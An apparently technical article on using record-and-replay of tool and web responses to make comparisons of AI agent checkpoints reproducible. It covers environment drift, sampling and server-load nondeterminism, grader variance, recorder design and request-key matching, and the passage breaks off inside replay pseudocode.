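# Record-and-replay of tool and web environments for reproducible agent comparisons

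## What record-and-replay does and why agent comparisons need it

Record-and-replay is a way of testing software that depends on outside services. In a first run, the software calls the real services, and a recorder stores each request and its response. In later runs, the stored responses replace the services. Evaluators of AI agents have adopted this method because agents work through tools and websites whose contents change from day to day. If a new version of an agent scores two points higher than the old one, the agent may have improved, or the services may have been in a better state when the new version was tested.

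### The agent and its environment

An agent is a language model run in a loop by a program called the harness. The harness puts the user's task and a list of available tools into a prompt. The model then writes either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request with a tool name and arguments. The harness executes the call, adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents this loop as a short algorithm. At step t, the model maps the current state s(t) to an action a(t), the environment returns an observation o(t), and the harness logs the pair and updates the state to s(t+1). The loop ends when the model signals that it is done or runs out of steps. In the paper's notation, a tool call consists of a server, a tool name and parameters. The servers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting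 language models to tools.

The environment is everything outside the agent that responds to its actions, including tools, websites, files, clocks and users. Its final state can matter more than anything the agent writes. In an example from Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent reports that a flight is booked, but the test is whether the reservation exists in the database. The guide also notes that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together.

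A checkpoint is a saved version of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Two checkpoints of the same agent may differ because a developer trained the model further or because the agent kept learning while in use. To compare them, an evaluator swaps the weights and keeps the harness, tasks and grading fixed. The environment should also stay fixed, but this is harder to do.

Many tools pass the agent's call on to a web service over HTTP, the protocol of the web. The tool sends a request with a method (GET to fetch something, POST to submit something), an address, header fields with details such as an access key, and sometimes a body. The server sends back a response with a three-digit status code, header fields and usually a body that holds the data. *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP/1.1)* (Fielding and Reschke, 2014) defines these parts, and the Internet Engineering Task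 Force (IETF) has since replaced it with *HTTP Semantics* (2022). Both documents describe HTTP as stateless, which means that a server can interpret each request without reference to earlier ones. The program behind the address may still depend on a database, a search ranking and a clock, so the same request can return something different an hour later.

Servers also limit how many requests a client may send in a given period. A client that exceeds its quota usually gets status code 429, "Too Many Requests", and an IETF draft, *RateLimit Header Fields for HTTP* (2021), notes that the response may include a Retry-After field with the time to wait. But *SilentProbe* (2026), a study of commercial APIs that agents use as tools, reports that one vendor signals a rate limit with a bare 400, the code for a malformed request. The experimenters had to repeat every such call to identify the problem,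 since only a malformed request fails every time.

### Two days, two tests

In *Firefly*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 5,144 tasks from calls to real MCP servers. One task is to find which domain was registered first, amazon.com or netflix.com, and by how many years. The reference solution makes two calls to whois_lookup, a tool that returns a domain's registration record. The records give 1994 for amazon.com and 1997 for netflix.com, so the answer is amazon.com, by three years.

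Suppose an evaluator tests two checkpoints on a task that requires looking up one date for amazon.com and another for netflix.com. Checkpoint A runs on Monday, and both lookups work. Checkpoint B, which is slightly better, runs on Tuesday, and the netflix.com lookup returns a 429 rate-limit error. If the harness waits and retries, the run only takes longer. If it doesn't, B has one of the two dates and must guess or give up. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which covers 21,730 agent runs, reports that agents failed silently when they hit a rate limit and neither retried nor reported the error.

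The trouble can also occur when the lookup returns no error. The service might change the layout of its records overnight and put the date of the last renewal where the date of first registration used to be. B then reads the wrong year and gives a wrong answer because the response has changed, although the registration dates and the correct answer are the same as on Monday.

A few such losses are enough to reverse a comparison. Let the test have 200 tasks, of which A solves 80 on Monday, and let B be good enough to solve 84 under the same conditions. If rate limits spoil six of those on Tuesday, B ends up with 78 and looks worse than A. Writing S(c, d) for the score of checkpoint c on day d, the measured difference splits into two parts:

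S(B, Tue) − S(A, Mon) = [S(B, Tue) − S(A, Tue)] + [S(A, Tue) − S(A, Mon)]

The evaluator wants the first bracket. The second is the amount by which A's score would have changed between the two days, which doesn't depend on B. If A would have lost the same six tasks on Tuesday, the brackets are +4 and −6, and the evaluator measures −2. Real gaps between checkpoints are often about this small. In the *Firefly* training run, for example, successive checkpoints differ by between 0.3 and 4 percentage points.

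Live services change a lot, according to the best measurement so far. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev et al., 2026) repeated the calls from 246 recorded agent runs on the live servers. Of the 938 calls that completed, 33% returned the recorded response. Nearly all the others succeeded but returned something different, and the experimenters could attribute a breakage to the server in only 0.4% of cases. An evaluator who watches for error messages would therefore miss most of the change. The 33% figure depends heavily on the mix of services, since almost half the calls went to legal and compliance servers. Developer tools reproduced their old responses 90% of the time, while scholarly and government sources did so 19–25% of the time. An earlier run of the same experiment lost nine of its ten Wikipedia traces because the experimenters' own requests had triggered a rate limit.

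Services also disappear. Liu and colleagues checked remotely hosted MCP servers every week for three months, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%.

A changed response does not necessarily change the score, though, and the evidence on scores is more mixed. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) grades agents on 77 everyday tasks by checking their claims against the live web pages they cite. When one set of stored outputs was graded again later, the mean score fell from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30, although the outputs had not changed. But when three agents were run afresh 30 days apart and each run was graded promptly, scores did not systematically decline. The ranking of the three stayed the same, and so did 299 of 342 pairwise orderings on individual tasks. Live testing can apparently separate agents whose scores are far apart, provided that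 each run is graded promptly, but this result does not show that it can separate two checkpoints a point or two apart.

A change of environment seems to affect some agents more than others, so one cannot correct for it by subtracting the same amount from every score. *WorkWorlds* (2026) ran the same eight office tasks in two versions of a company's files. The pass rate was 68.0% in the version that existed before the tasks and 76.7% in the version that experts had selected for them, and the three agents gained by different amounts, so the gaps between them changed. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) found that changing the computing resources produced a 6-point spread on a coding benchmark, with the model, harness and tasks all fixed. On one task, some models began by installing a large set of libraries and ran out of memory under tight limits, while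 others avoided this by writing the mathematics from scratch, so which model looks better may depend on the limit. Anthropic's engineers also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, though they did not measure this formally.

The simplest remedy is to alternate runs of the two checkpoints on the same day. This removes most of the drift and is worth doing whenever the comparison has to be live. However, the evaluator must rerun the old checkpoint for every new one, which doubles the load on services that already limit requests, and nobody can repeat the comparison a month later. Controlling the tools also does not eliminate every change. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, ran the two arms of one experiment on consecutive days, so its measured gain includes any change at the hosted service that supplied the model.

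### Three ways to hold the environment still

The most literal way is to replay stored responses. This requires one set of live calls and some storage, and it works only for actions in the recording. The set of calls can be small. In *SilentProbe*, 815 tool calls included only 44 distinct ones, because different models tended to choose identical arguments. For the domain task, a recording of the two lookups works for any checkpoint that makes them, but it returns nothing useful to one that queries a different registration service instead.

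Software developers have long used record-and-replay debuggers, which capture a program's whole execution so that a crash can be reproduced exactly. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) places its own tool for recording agents in this tradition. Web developers use a lighter version in libraries such as VCR, a Ruby library that saves HTTP requests and responses to a file called a cassette and plays the file back whenever the tests run. Cassettes work well for these tests because a test normally executes the same code and sends the same requests each time, whereas an agent that runs on a language model may send different requests on each run.

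An evaluator can also save the system that produces the responses. A state snapshot is a copy of that system's files, database and memory, which the evaluator restores before each trial. The agent then acts on the real program and gets a response to any action the program supports, but the evaluator needs the program and its data and has to pay to run a copy for every trial. This is feasible for a company's internal ticket system but mostly not for the domain task, because the registration records belong to outside registries.

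When evaluators have no saved copy of the state they need, they sometimes rebuild it by starting fresh and repeating the recorded actions. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, did this for software-repair tasks, and 99.99% of the 11,702 repeated commands gave the same return code as before. But repeating the actions in the real program doesn't always reproduce the run. When Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, tried this with AppWorld, a test environment of everyday apps, only 42 of 71 recorded runs matched in printed output, database changes and final verdict. Most of the mismatches were in printed text, and the database changes and verdict matched in 66 runs. Resetting the random-number generator before each step raised the number of full matches from 42 to 68.

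The remaining option is simulation, in which a program, now often a language model, writes the response without running the tool. A simulator can respond to any action, typically with one model call per response, but nothing ensures that the response is true. For example, a simulator asked for the record of netflix.com might return a correctly formatted entry with the wrong year. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) warns that a simulator that drifts away from the real system over a long run can mislead the agent. It also cites evidence that simulated users are too cooperative and make agents look more competent than they are.

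In practice, people mix these methods. For instance, the simulator that comes with *Firefly* replays a stored response when it has one and uses a language model for near matches.

### Two meanings of "identical inputs"

Evaluators who use any of these methods often say that both checkpoints received identical inputs. The phrase can mean two things, and confusing them causes a lot of misunderstanding about replay.

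A reproducible comparison can mean that both checkpoints saw the same sequence of observations. This is easy to arrange when the model answers a single question. For an agent, it holds only as long as the two checkpoints act alike, since each action determines what the agent sees next. Gonuguntla describes an agent and its environment as a closed loop, whereas replaying a fixed log assumes an open loop, in which the agent's actions don't affect what it observes. To test this assumption, she restarted recorded runs from a point 30% of the way through and let a different model continue. The new model's first action differed from the recorded one in 74–77% of cases. When the original model continued its own run, its first action differed in 6% or 35% of cases, depending on the model. The two models had 4 and 14 billion parameters, and neighbouring checkpoints of one model probably act alike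 for longer, but there is little reason to expect them to do so for dozens of steps.

The other meaning is that both checkpoints faced the same rule for answering actions, and in this sense a comparison of agents can be fair over a whole run. The environment can be modeled as a function E that takes everything the agent has done so far and gives the next observation, o(t) = E(a(1), …, a(t)). Two checkpoints can face the same E and get different observations. If A looks up amazon.com first and B looks up netflix.com first, their first observations differ, but each would have received the other's record had it made the other's request.

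Applying the same rule to every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the rule may be a bad one. Kamiński and colleagues give every model the same recorded world and return an error for any call that has no counterpart in the recording. They allow extra calls and, within limits, a different order of steps, but acknowledge that an agent that finds a truly new route will fail. They chose this design to make results comparable. But the recording came from one agent's successful run, so a checkpoint that works similarly will get fewer errors than one that has learned a different and possibly better way to solve the task.

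## Why two runs of the same agent differ

Replaying tool responses removes only some of the differences between runs. Kamiński and colleagues gave each agent three attempts at every task, using recorded tool responses and a scoring program with no language model. The strongest agents still succeeded on a single attempt 7–8 percentage points more often than they succeeded on all three. The two rates would have been equal if the runs had been identical. The remaining variation must come from the model, the server that runs it or the harness, and replay does little to control these.

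### The environment

*StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) is an early audit of drift in ToolBench, a 2023 benchmark in which agents call a large collection of public APIs. The researchers had a language model write calls to these APIs, and only 44.4% succeeded. Most of the others failed because the API was unavailable, though some errors came from mistakes in the benchmark's copy of the documentation. When they reran four agents from the original paper, all four scored below the published figures. To test whether unavailable tools could cause such a decline, they made a random 10%, 20% or 50% of the working tools return a failure message, and success rates fell considerably as more tools failed. In response, they built a virtual server that stores and simulates API responses.

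Benchmarks on the live web have the same problem today. WebVoyager has 643 tasks on 15 websites. *Back to Basics* (2026) kept 536 of them because some tasks were outdated and some sites blocked the agent's network. *RMSWeb* (2026) kept 588, so the two papers' "WebVoyager" scores come from different tests. The selection matters, since one agent in *Back to Basics* scored 60.3% on all 643 tasks and 69.2% on the 536. *WebFovea* (2026) tried an agent on 100 live-web tasks. In that test, 13 reference answers no longer matched the site or used a different definition, and the experimenters could not reach 16 of the sites.

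Replay removes drift for any request in the recording, but the reference answer must date from the same time as the recording. *WebFovea* recommends keeping a timestamped screenshot with each reference answer, which would make a mismatch easy to spot.

When replaying a recording, the evaluator has to set the clock in the prompt, and in any tool that still runs, to the time of the recording. If the stored pages date from March but the harness puts today's date into the prompt, an agent that has to book a room for "next Friday" will ask for a date that the recording doesn't contain. On live sites, the dates in the tasks can expire instead. In WebVoyager, 64 hotel and flight tasks contain dates in 2023 or 2024, and *Back to Basics* moved these forward by three years to keep the tasks usable.

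Some tools return random values, such as a new order number for each purchase. Replay repeats the stored value, so it removes this source of variation too. The variation returns when the evaluator instead restores a snapshot and runs the real program, which is why resetting the random-number generator helped so much in the AppWorld experiment. Browsers add randomness within the page, which must be handled separately.

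Search engines reorder their results over time, and many sites adapt what they show to the user's account, location or history. Replay removes this variation by preserving the pages served to one account in one place on one day. Another laboratory that records the same tasks itself may therefore get a different test. *Back to Basics* dropped nine sites with 20 tasks from the Online-Mind2Web benchmark because those sites blocked the agent's network, and a different network might not have been blocked.

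Rate limits and outages cannot affect a replayed call, since no request reaches the live service, but they can affect the recording. If the recorder stores a 429 error, every later version of the agent will receive that error. This is reproducible but probably not what the evaluator wanted to test, so evaluators need to check recordings for such errors. They may keep a few on purpose, as Guo and colleagues did to make their stored responses more realistic.

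### The harness

A harness normally sets a time limit for each tool call. If the limit is 30 seconds and a slow service takes 29 seconds on Monday and 31 on Tuesday, the agent gets its data on Monday and an error on Tuesday. Replay prevents this kind of timeout because stored responses arrive almost at once. It doesn't fully solve the problem when the time limit covers the whole run, because whether a run reaches that limit also depends on how fast the model's server is that day. Limiting steps or tokens instead of time avoids this.

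Many agents can make several tool calls at once. In the domain task, a checkpoint might request the records of amazon.com and netflix.com together. If the harness adds each result to the prompt as it arrives, the amazon.com record can come first in one run and second in the next, so the model reads two different prompts. Replay alone doesn't solve this, since stored responses can also arrive in either order when the harness handles the calls in parallel. The harness should wait for both results and add them in the order the model requested them.

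Retries can hide a brief failure from the agent or make it worse. If a booking service completes a reservation but its reply arrives too late, a harness that retries may book twice. Under replay, the same failure either always occurs or never does, if the harness follows a fixed retry rule and doesn't randomize its waiting times.

### Sampling

The model adds variation of its own, and replaying the tools does nothing about it. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token i a score z(i), and a function known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

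p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

The server then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. A higher temperature, T, gives unlikely tokens a better chance, and at temperature zero the server takes the token with the highest score.

Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked models the same multiple-choice questions ten times. At low temperatures, models with 2–8 billion parameters typically gave the same answer in at least nine of the ten trials on only 50–80% of questions. Three models with 50–80 billion parameters did so on 87–99%. Overall accuracy barely changed from one trial to the next, even for the inconsistent models. An agent has to make dozens of choices in a row, so its runs have more chances to differ than these single answers did.

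An evaluator who runs the model can make the random draws repeatable by fixing their seed, the number from which the computer generates them. This works only if the scores are also the same in both runs, and often they aren't, as explained below.

Setting the temperature to zero can change an agent's performance without making its runs more consistent. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. In one harness, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of them at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature zero. Another model, Devstral-2, did about equally well at 0.2 and at zero. The spread between runs did not shrink at temperature zero, and for some agents it grew.

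### Server load

Even at temperature zero, where the output should in theory be the same every time, it often differs between runs because of rounding. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after every addition, so the total can depend on the order in which it adds the numbers.

For example, suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates a token's score by adding 0.3, 0.3, 100 and −100. The exact total is 0.6.

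- From left to right, 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. Then 0.6 + 100 = 100.6, which rounds to 101, and 101 − 100 = 1.
- In two halves, 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 and 100 − 100 = 0. Then 0.6 + 0 = 0.6.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of predicting the next word in "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and". Suppose the score of "eggs" is a sum that, because of rounding errors, comes to 1 when its terms are added in one order and 0.6 in another. The score of "butter" is the sum of four terms of 0.2, which is 0.8 in either order. The next word is then "eggs" with the first order and "butter" with the second. Real hardware makes much smaller errors, so the word changes only when two candidates are almost tied, as in the paper's example, where the probabilities are 0.500 and 0.499.

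The order of addition can change with the size of the batch, the group of user requests that a server computes together on a graphics processor (GPU). The programs that do the arithmetic, known as kernels, divide the work among the GPU's cores. A large batch provides enough work for each core to compute whole sums by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum across several cores and then combines the results. The same request may therefore be added up in a different order depending on how busy the server is.

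Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, identifies changes in the batch in which a request is processed as the main reason hosted models vary at temperature zero. The user can neither see nor control the batch. Many people had blamed the unpredictable order in which GPU cores finish, but the kernels used to generate text normally give exactly the same result when they process exactly the same batch again. The lab asked one model 1,000 times at temperature zero to tell it about the physicist Richard Feynman and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

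The effect of server load on benchmark answers can be modest. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) varied only the load on a server, and 33 of 1,319 answers to school mathematics problems changed.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran the same prompts 50 times alongside different sets of other prompts and recorded token probabilities instead of the text. Probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 varied most, while those near 0 or 1 barely moved. The scores that softmax converts into probabilities varied by similar amounts at all probability levels, so the difference comes from softmax. With two candidate tokens and temperature 1, a small change δ in the gap between their scores changes a token's probability p by about p(1 − p)δ. If δ is 0.1, a probability of 0.5 moves by 0.025 and a probability of 0.99 by about 0.001.

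The variation was about the same across model sizes and makers and grew with batch size. Fu and colleagues suggest that one could estimate a model's sensitivity from the token probabilities of a single run. They did not test this on benchmark scores, but it would take much less compute than repeating every run. It also follows that longer outputs are more likely to vary, which is a problem for agents because they often produce long outputs.

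### Making the model repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test, the time for 1,000 short requests rose from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 with an improved kernel. vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for serving models, have since added modes based on this idea.

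These modes slow inference. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath et al., 2026) found that SGLang's mode reduced throughput by 24–36% when it applied to all requests. The mode also slows every request in a batch, even if only one needs a repeatable answer. In a batch of 11 requests where only one did, total throughput fell by 56%.

In their alternative, verified speculation, the server first generates a few dozen tokens in the usual fast way. It then recomputes them in a block of fixed size, so the order of addition is always the same. If both passes agree, the server keeps the tokens. If they first disagree at, say, the tenth token, it keeps the first nine, takes the tenth from the check, discards the rest and continues from there. It also replaces the fast pass's intermediate results with those from the check, because small rounding errors in them could affect later tokens. Requests that don't need repeatable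 answers skip the check. In the test with 11 requests, throughput stayed within 3% of normal. When every request needed the check, the server had to recompute at most 11% of its tokens.

By November 2026 the slowdown had shrunk further. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that runs differ because the serving program switches between kernels as the batch changes. *Detent* fixes the values that determine this choice. It takes 1.04–1.17 times as long per token as an ordinary server, compared with 1.67–10.3 times for the built-in modes of vLLM and SGLang. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the batch shape constant instead and adds 5.4–6.9% to the response time.

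A mode labelled "deterministic" does not guarantee identical results. *Vosti* (2026) reports that scores still differed in both built-in modes when the experimenters varied the batch size, how the server split long prompts, and whether it reused earlier work on the same opening text. Such reuse matters particularly for agents, because each step resends the whole history with a little added at the end, and servers save time by reusing what they have already computed. Evaluators should test their own setup by running one checkpoint twice under different loads.

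None of this is available to evaluators who use a model through an API. Joshi and colleagues point out that providers may also replace the model behind a name without notice, and that OpenAI promises only "mostly consistent" results even with a fixed seed. These evaluators can record the version information the provider returns and repeat the runs.

Joshi and colleagues argue that determinism is the wrong goal, because a single fixed answer hides how often the model would fail. This seems overstated as a general case against deterministic servers, but it is right about measurement. If an agent solves a task 60% of the time, one deterministic run records either a success or a failure and doesn't reveal that rate. Determinism is more useful for finding faults in the test itself. If the model and the tools are both repeatable and two runs of the same checkpoint still differ, some input is missing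 from the recording.

### The grader

When a language model grades the runs, its grades vary too. ToolBench used GPT-3.5 to classify each task as solvable or unsolvable, and counted every unsolvable task as a pass. Guo and colleagues repeated this evaluation six times on the same 200 tasks, three times for each of two agent strategies. The number of tasks that were classified as solvable ranged from 116 to 168. As a result, the pass rate ranged from 31.5% to 55.0%, although the number of answers GPT-3.5 accepted as solutions stayed between 16 and 22. One strategy looked far better than the other mainly because more of its tasks had been classified as unsolvable.

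The experimenters then fixed the list of solvable tasks and switched the grader to GPT-4 Turbo. When it graded the same runs three times, average scores still varied by 0.6–1.7 points either way. Replaying the tools cannot remove this variation because it comes from the grading model. It is better to check the result with a program where possible, and otherwise to keep the grading model fixed and average several gradings.

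A program that always gives the same verdict may still be wrong. Human annotators agreed with Kamiński and colleagues' scoring program in 74% of cases. Software tests can also be flaky, meaning they sometimes fail on correct code. In *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses*, Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues (2026) examined 48 runs in which a coding agent using their method failed on an issue it had solved without it. Three of these runs failed only because of a flaky test unrelated to the agent's changes.

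### How a small difference grows

Since each prompt contains the whole history, the model draws its next action, in the notation used earlier, from

p(a(t+1) | task, a(1), o(1), …, a(t), o(t))

A changed token in a(1), or a changed response o(1), becomes part of the input to every later step, so the two runs tend to move further apart. Outputs also diverge within a single answer. Gond and colleagues found that outputs under different loads often agreed for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference they hardly ever matched for more than a few tokens at a time.

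Bjarnason and colleagues compared two attempts by the same model, both at temperature zero, to add a method to a class in Django, a web framework. The first 93 tokens were identical. At token 94, one run started planning to search for the class, and the other to check the source code. The first run then searched a single file and put the new method in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

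Runs of the same agent diverge early. For DeepSWE-preview, half of all pairs of runs had diverged by token 5 at temperature 1.0 and by token 56 at temperature 0. Longer tasks give runs more chances to diverge, and *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, found the largest variation on tasks involving several applications.

Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature ten times, and the best and worst runs of each combination differed by 2.2–6.0 points. Gaps between checkpoints are often no larger than this, so one run of each is not enough to tell them apart.

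Two runs can also have similar totals but succeed on different tasks. Smytzek and colleagues repeated runs of coding agents on 300 issues. The totals for two runs of the same agent never differed by more than seven issues, but the runs disagreed on 12–73 individual issues. If 40 tasks change between failure and success from one checkpoint to another, much of this may therefore be chance.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) expresses the same problem as a ratio, the intraclass correlation. It divides the variance between tasks by the total variance, which also includes the variance between repeated attempts at one task. A value of 1 would mean an agent always gets the same score on a given task. On GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, the values ranged from 0.304 to 0.774, depending on the model. At 0.304, about 70% of the variance comes from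 inconsistency on the same task. The ratio doesn't separate the causes of that inconsistency, so it can't show how much replay would remove.

| Source | Size, where measured | Removed by replaying tool responses? | Remedy for what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 44.4% of ToolBench calls succeeded in 2024 (Guo and colleagues); 33% of repeated calls returned the recorded response in 2026 (Kamiński and colleagues) | Yes, for recorded requests | Take reference answers from the date of the recording |
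| Clocks | – | Partly | Set the prompt and tools to the date of the recording |
| Random outputs, search ranking, personalisation | – | Yes, but only one user's view survives | Note the account, location and date |
| Rate limits and outages | – | Yes, unless the recording contains the error | Check recordings for errors |
| Timeouts, parallel calls, retries | – | Partly | Limit steps, not seconds; keep the order of requests; fix the retry rule |
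| Sampling | Small models answered consistently on about 50–80% of questions (Pinhanez and colleagues) | No | Repeat runs; fix the seed if the scores are repeatable |
| Server load | 33 of 1,319 answers changed (Xin and colleagues) | No | Batch-invariant kernels or verified speculation; otherwise repeat runs |
| Silent model updates | – | No | Record the version; serve the model oneself |
| Language-model grader | 0.6–1.7 points either way on the same runs (Guo and colleagues) | No | Check with a program, or fix the grader and average |
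| All sources together, on coding tasks | 2.2–6.0 points between the best and worst of ten runs (Bjarnason and colleagues) | Not tested | Several runs per task |

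## Recording and replaying tool and API responses

To replay tool responses, an evaluator places a recorder between the agent and its tools. The hard part is deciding when a new call matches a recorded one.

Developers built most of the available recorders for debugging, and these usually store the model's replies as well as tool responses. Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* (2026) describes a recorder that saves an agent's exchanges with the model provider to a cassette and plays them back in milliseconds. Replaying these exchanges is useful for testing the harness, but a comparison of checkpoints has to run the model live, since a stored reply would replace the checkpoint's own. The evaluator should send model requests to the checkpoint and only tool calls to the recording.

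### Where to intercept the calls

The simplest place to record tool calls is in the harness's own code, where a developer wraps each tool function to record its arguments and result. Chawla and Koul's Chronicle does this with a one-line annotation above each function. It requires access to the code, and any function the developer forgets to annotate still runs live during replay.

If the tools use MCP, the recorder can instead act as an MCP proxy, a server that forwards messages to the real one. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder that includes such a proxy for agents whose code the user cannot change. An MCP proxy records tool names and arguments as the model wrote them, but it can't record calls to tools that don't use MCP.

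A third option is a proxy that handles all of the agent's web traffic. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) presents agrepl, a recorder that uses such a proxy. The user starts the agent through agrepl, which works with any programming language and needs no changes to the agent. To read encrypted traffic, such a proxy has to decrypt it and encrypt it again, so the agent's machine must trust the proxy's certificate. NovaFabric's developer ruled this out and has the user point the agent at the proxy's address instead.

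A web proxy also misses some requests. If whois_lookup contacts the registry over the WHOIS protocol instead of HTTP, an HTTP proxy doesn't capture the request. If the tool runs on a remote MCP server, it sends its requests from that server, so the proxy captures only the messages between the agent and the server.

One tool call can produce several HTTP requests because of retries and redirects. Earlier versions of NovaFabric counted some model calls twice for a similar reason, so it now labels each HTTP attempt with the call it belongs to. Tool calls seem the best level to record when comparing checkpoints, since they show the agent's choices. A network block can then stop any requests that the tool wrappers miss.

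Evaluators should also check that the recorder replays tool responses. In an earlier paper on the same system, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) replayed ten recorded runs. None made a live model call, but only two finished within the 300-second limit. The other eight got stuck on network steps because NovaFabric had replayed the model's replies but left the tools live. Yet its log listed every tool call as served from the recording. Later versions do replay responses from MCP tools and Python tools that the developer has declared, but Seyedkazemi Ardebili has not yet repeated the experiment with them.

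### What to store

Each entry needs the request and the full response, and it should also include the time of the call, its duration and the tool's version. Recording text takes little time or storage. Chronicle adds a median of 23 microseconds per call and stores at most 1.44 KB. Some recorders save space or protect privacy by keeping only a hash of the result, a short fingerprint computed from the content. NovaFabric does this by default for certain tools. A recorder can use the hash to detect that a result has changed, but it can't recover the original result from the hash to return it to an agent.

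A recorder should also store errors in a form it can raise again. Suppose whois_lookup timed out during the original run and the harness retried it. If the replay returns that timeout as ordinary text, the harness won't retry, and the agent will read a message it never saw in the original run. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's recorder re-raises stored errors that came from model providers' libraries, but Chronicle does not yet re-raise any errors.

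A tool call's duration matters when a run has a time limit or the agent can see a clock. *AgentReplay (2026)*, a system for benchmarking the servers that run models, stores how long each tool call took and which calls had to wait for others. During replay, it waits for the stored time without running the tool, so it doesn't repeat side effects such as sending an email. A comparison that limits steps instead of time can usually skip the waiting.

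A recorder can also change the run it is recording. One part of NovaFabric used to read each response to the end to measure its size, so streamed responses reached the agent only once they were complete. If storage fails, NovaFabric logs the failure and lets the agent continue, which is sensible in production but leaves a gap in the recording. It counts the records it drops, and an evaluator should check that count before using the recording in a comparison.

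### Building the request key

A key function K turns each request into a string, called the request key, and two requests count as the same if their keys are equal. The agent framework ActiveGraph uses a simple key, the tool's name plus a hash of its arguments (Nakajima, 2026, *The Log is the Agent*).

Now take the domain task, and suppose that whois_lookup has two optional arguments, format (default "json") and raw (default false). One checkpoint made the first call below during recording, and another makes the second during replay:

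```
Recorded   id 81, 10:02:11   whois_lookup {"format": "json", "domain": "amazon.com"}
New        id 17, 15:40:53   whois_lookup {"domain": "Amazon.com", "raw": false}
Key        whois_lookup | domain=amazon.com | format=json | raw=false
```

Both calls ask for the same record, so they should have the same key. To get there, the key function makes several changes:

- It puts the domain in lower case, because domain names are not case-sensitive. This is a rule for one argument of one tool. File names on Linux and many web addresses do depend on case.
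- It sorts the arguments by name. The order of items inside a list should stay as it is, since a tool may, for example, sort a table by the first column in the list and then by the second.
- It fills in missing defaults from the tool's definition, which must be the version that was in use at the time of the recording.
- It drops the call identifier. Docker notes that OpenAI generates these at random for every request, which would otherwise break replay.
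- It drops the time at which the harness sent the call. A date among the arguments, such as the first night of a hotel booking, is part of the question and has to stay.

Other parts of web requests also change between requests. The HTTP library of Node.js, a program for running JavaScript, lets the user remove "cache-busting" parameters, which are random values that force a server to send a fresh copy. *Request Matching*, the guide to the Python library requests-cache, uses access tokens as an example of a parameter to ignore, because they change often without affecting the response. This is true only while the agent uses one account. If it can log in as two customers, the key must at least identify the customer making the request.

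Ignoring too much of a request merges requests that need different answers. Mockzilla, a tool for imitating web APIs, by default builds the key from the pattern of an address instead of the actual address. If the lookup service uses addresses of the form /whois/{domain}, the requests for amazon.com and netflix.com get the same key. The agent could receive the 1994 record twice and conclude that both companies registered their domains in the same year. The user can prevent this by listing the domain as a field to match.

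Ignoring too little causes needless misses, potentially many. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) repeated 19 tasks with six models, for 1,140 runs in total. The agents were fairly consistent in which tools they called and in what order, with an average consistency score of 0.87, but less consistent in the arguments they passed, with a score of 0.69. An exact key would therefore miss some calls even when the checkpoint hasn't changed.

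Lu and colleagues tested a base model and 15 later checkpoints on *Firefly*. Of 124,765 tool calls, 33.1% matched a stored input byte for byte. A language model judged that another 18.4% meant the same as a stored call, for example when the only difference was a plural search term. This recovers many calls that an exact key would miss, but a real search engine may well return different results for the plural, and the researchers could not check these matches against the live service.

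When in doubt, it is better to keep a field in the key, because a needless miss shows up in the log, while a false hit looks like any other response. *TomasuLLM (2026)*, a system that runs agents' tool calls ahead of time, applies this principle to test results. It drops the duration, process numbers and temporary file paths, and requires all fields that the developer has not marked as droppable to match exactly.

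### Looking up the response

With a key function in place, the basic algorithm is short. The recorder keeps a list of responses for each key and counts how often the current run has used that key:

```
record(request):
    start = time()
    result = call_tool(request)            # a response or an error
    r = redact(request)
    append (r, redact(result), start, time() - start, tool_version)
        to recording[K(r)]
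    return result

replay(request):                           # count starts at 0 in every run
    k = K(redact(request))
    n = count[k]
    count[k] = n + 1
    if n < length(recording[k]):
        return or raise the result in recording[k][n]
    return fallback(request)
```

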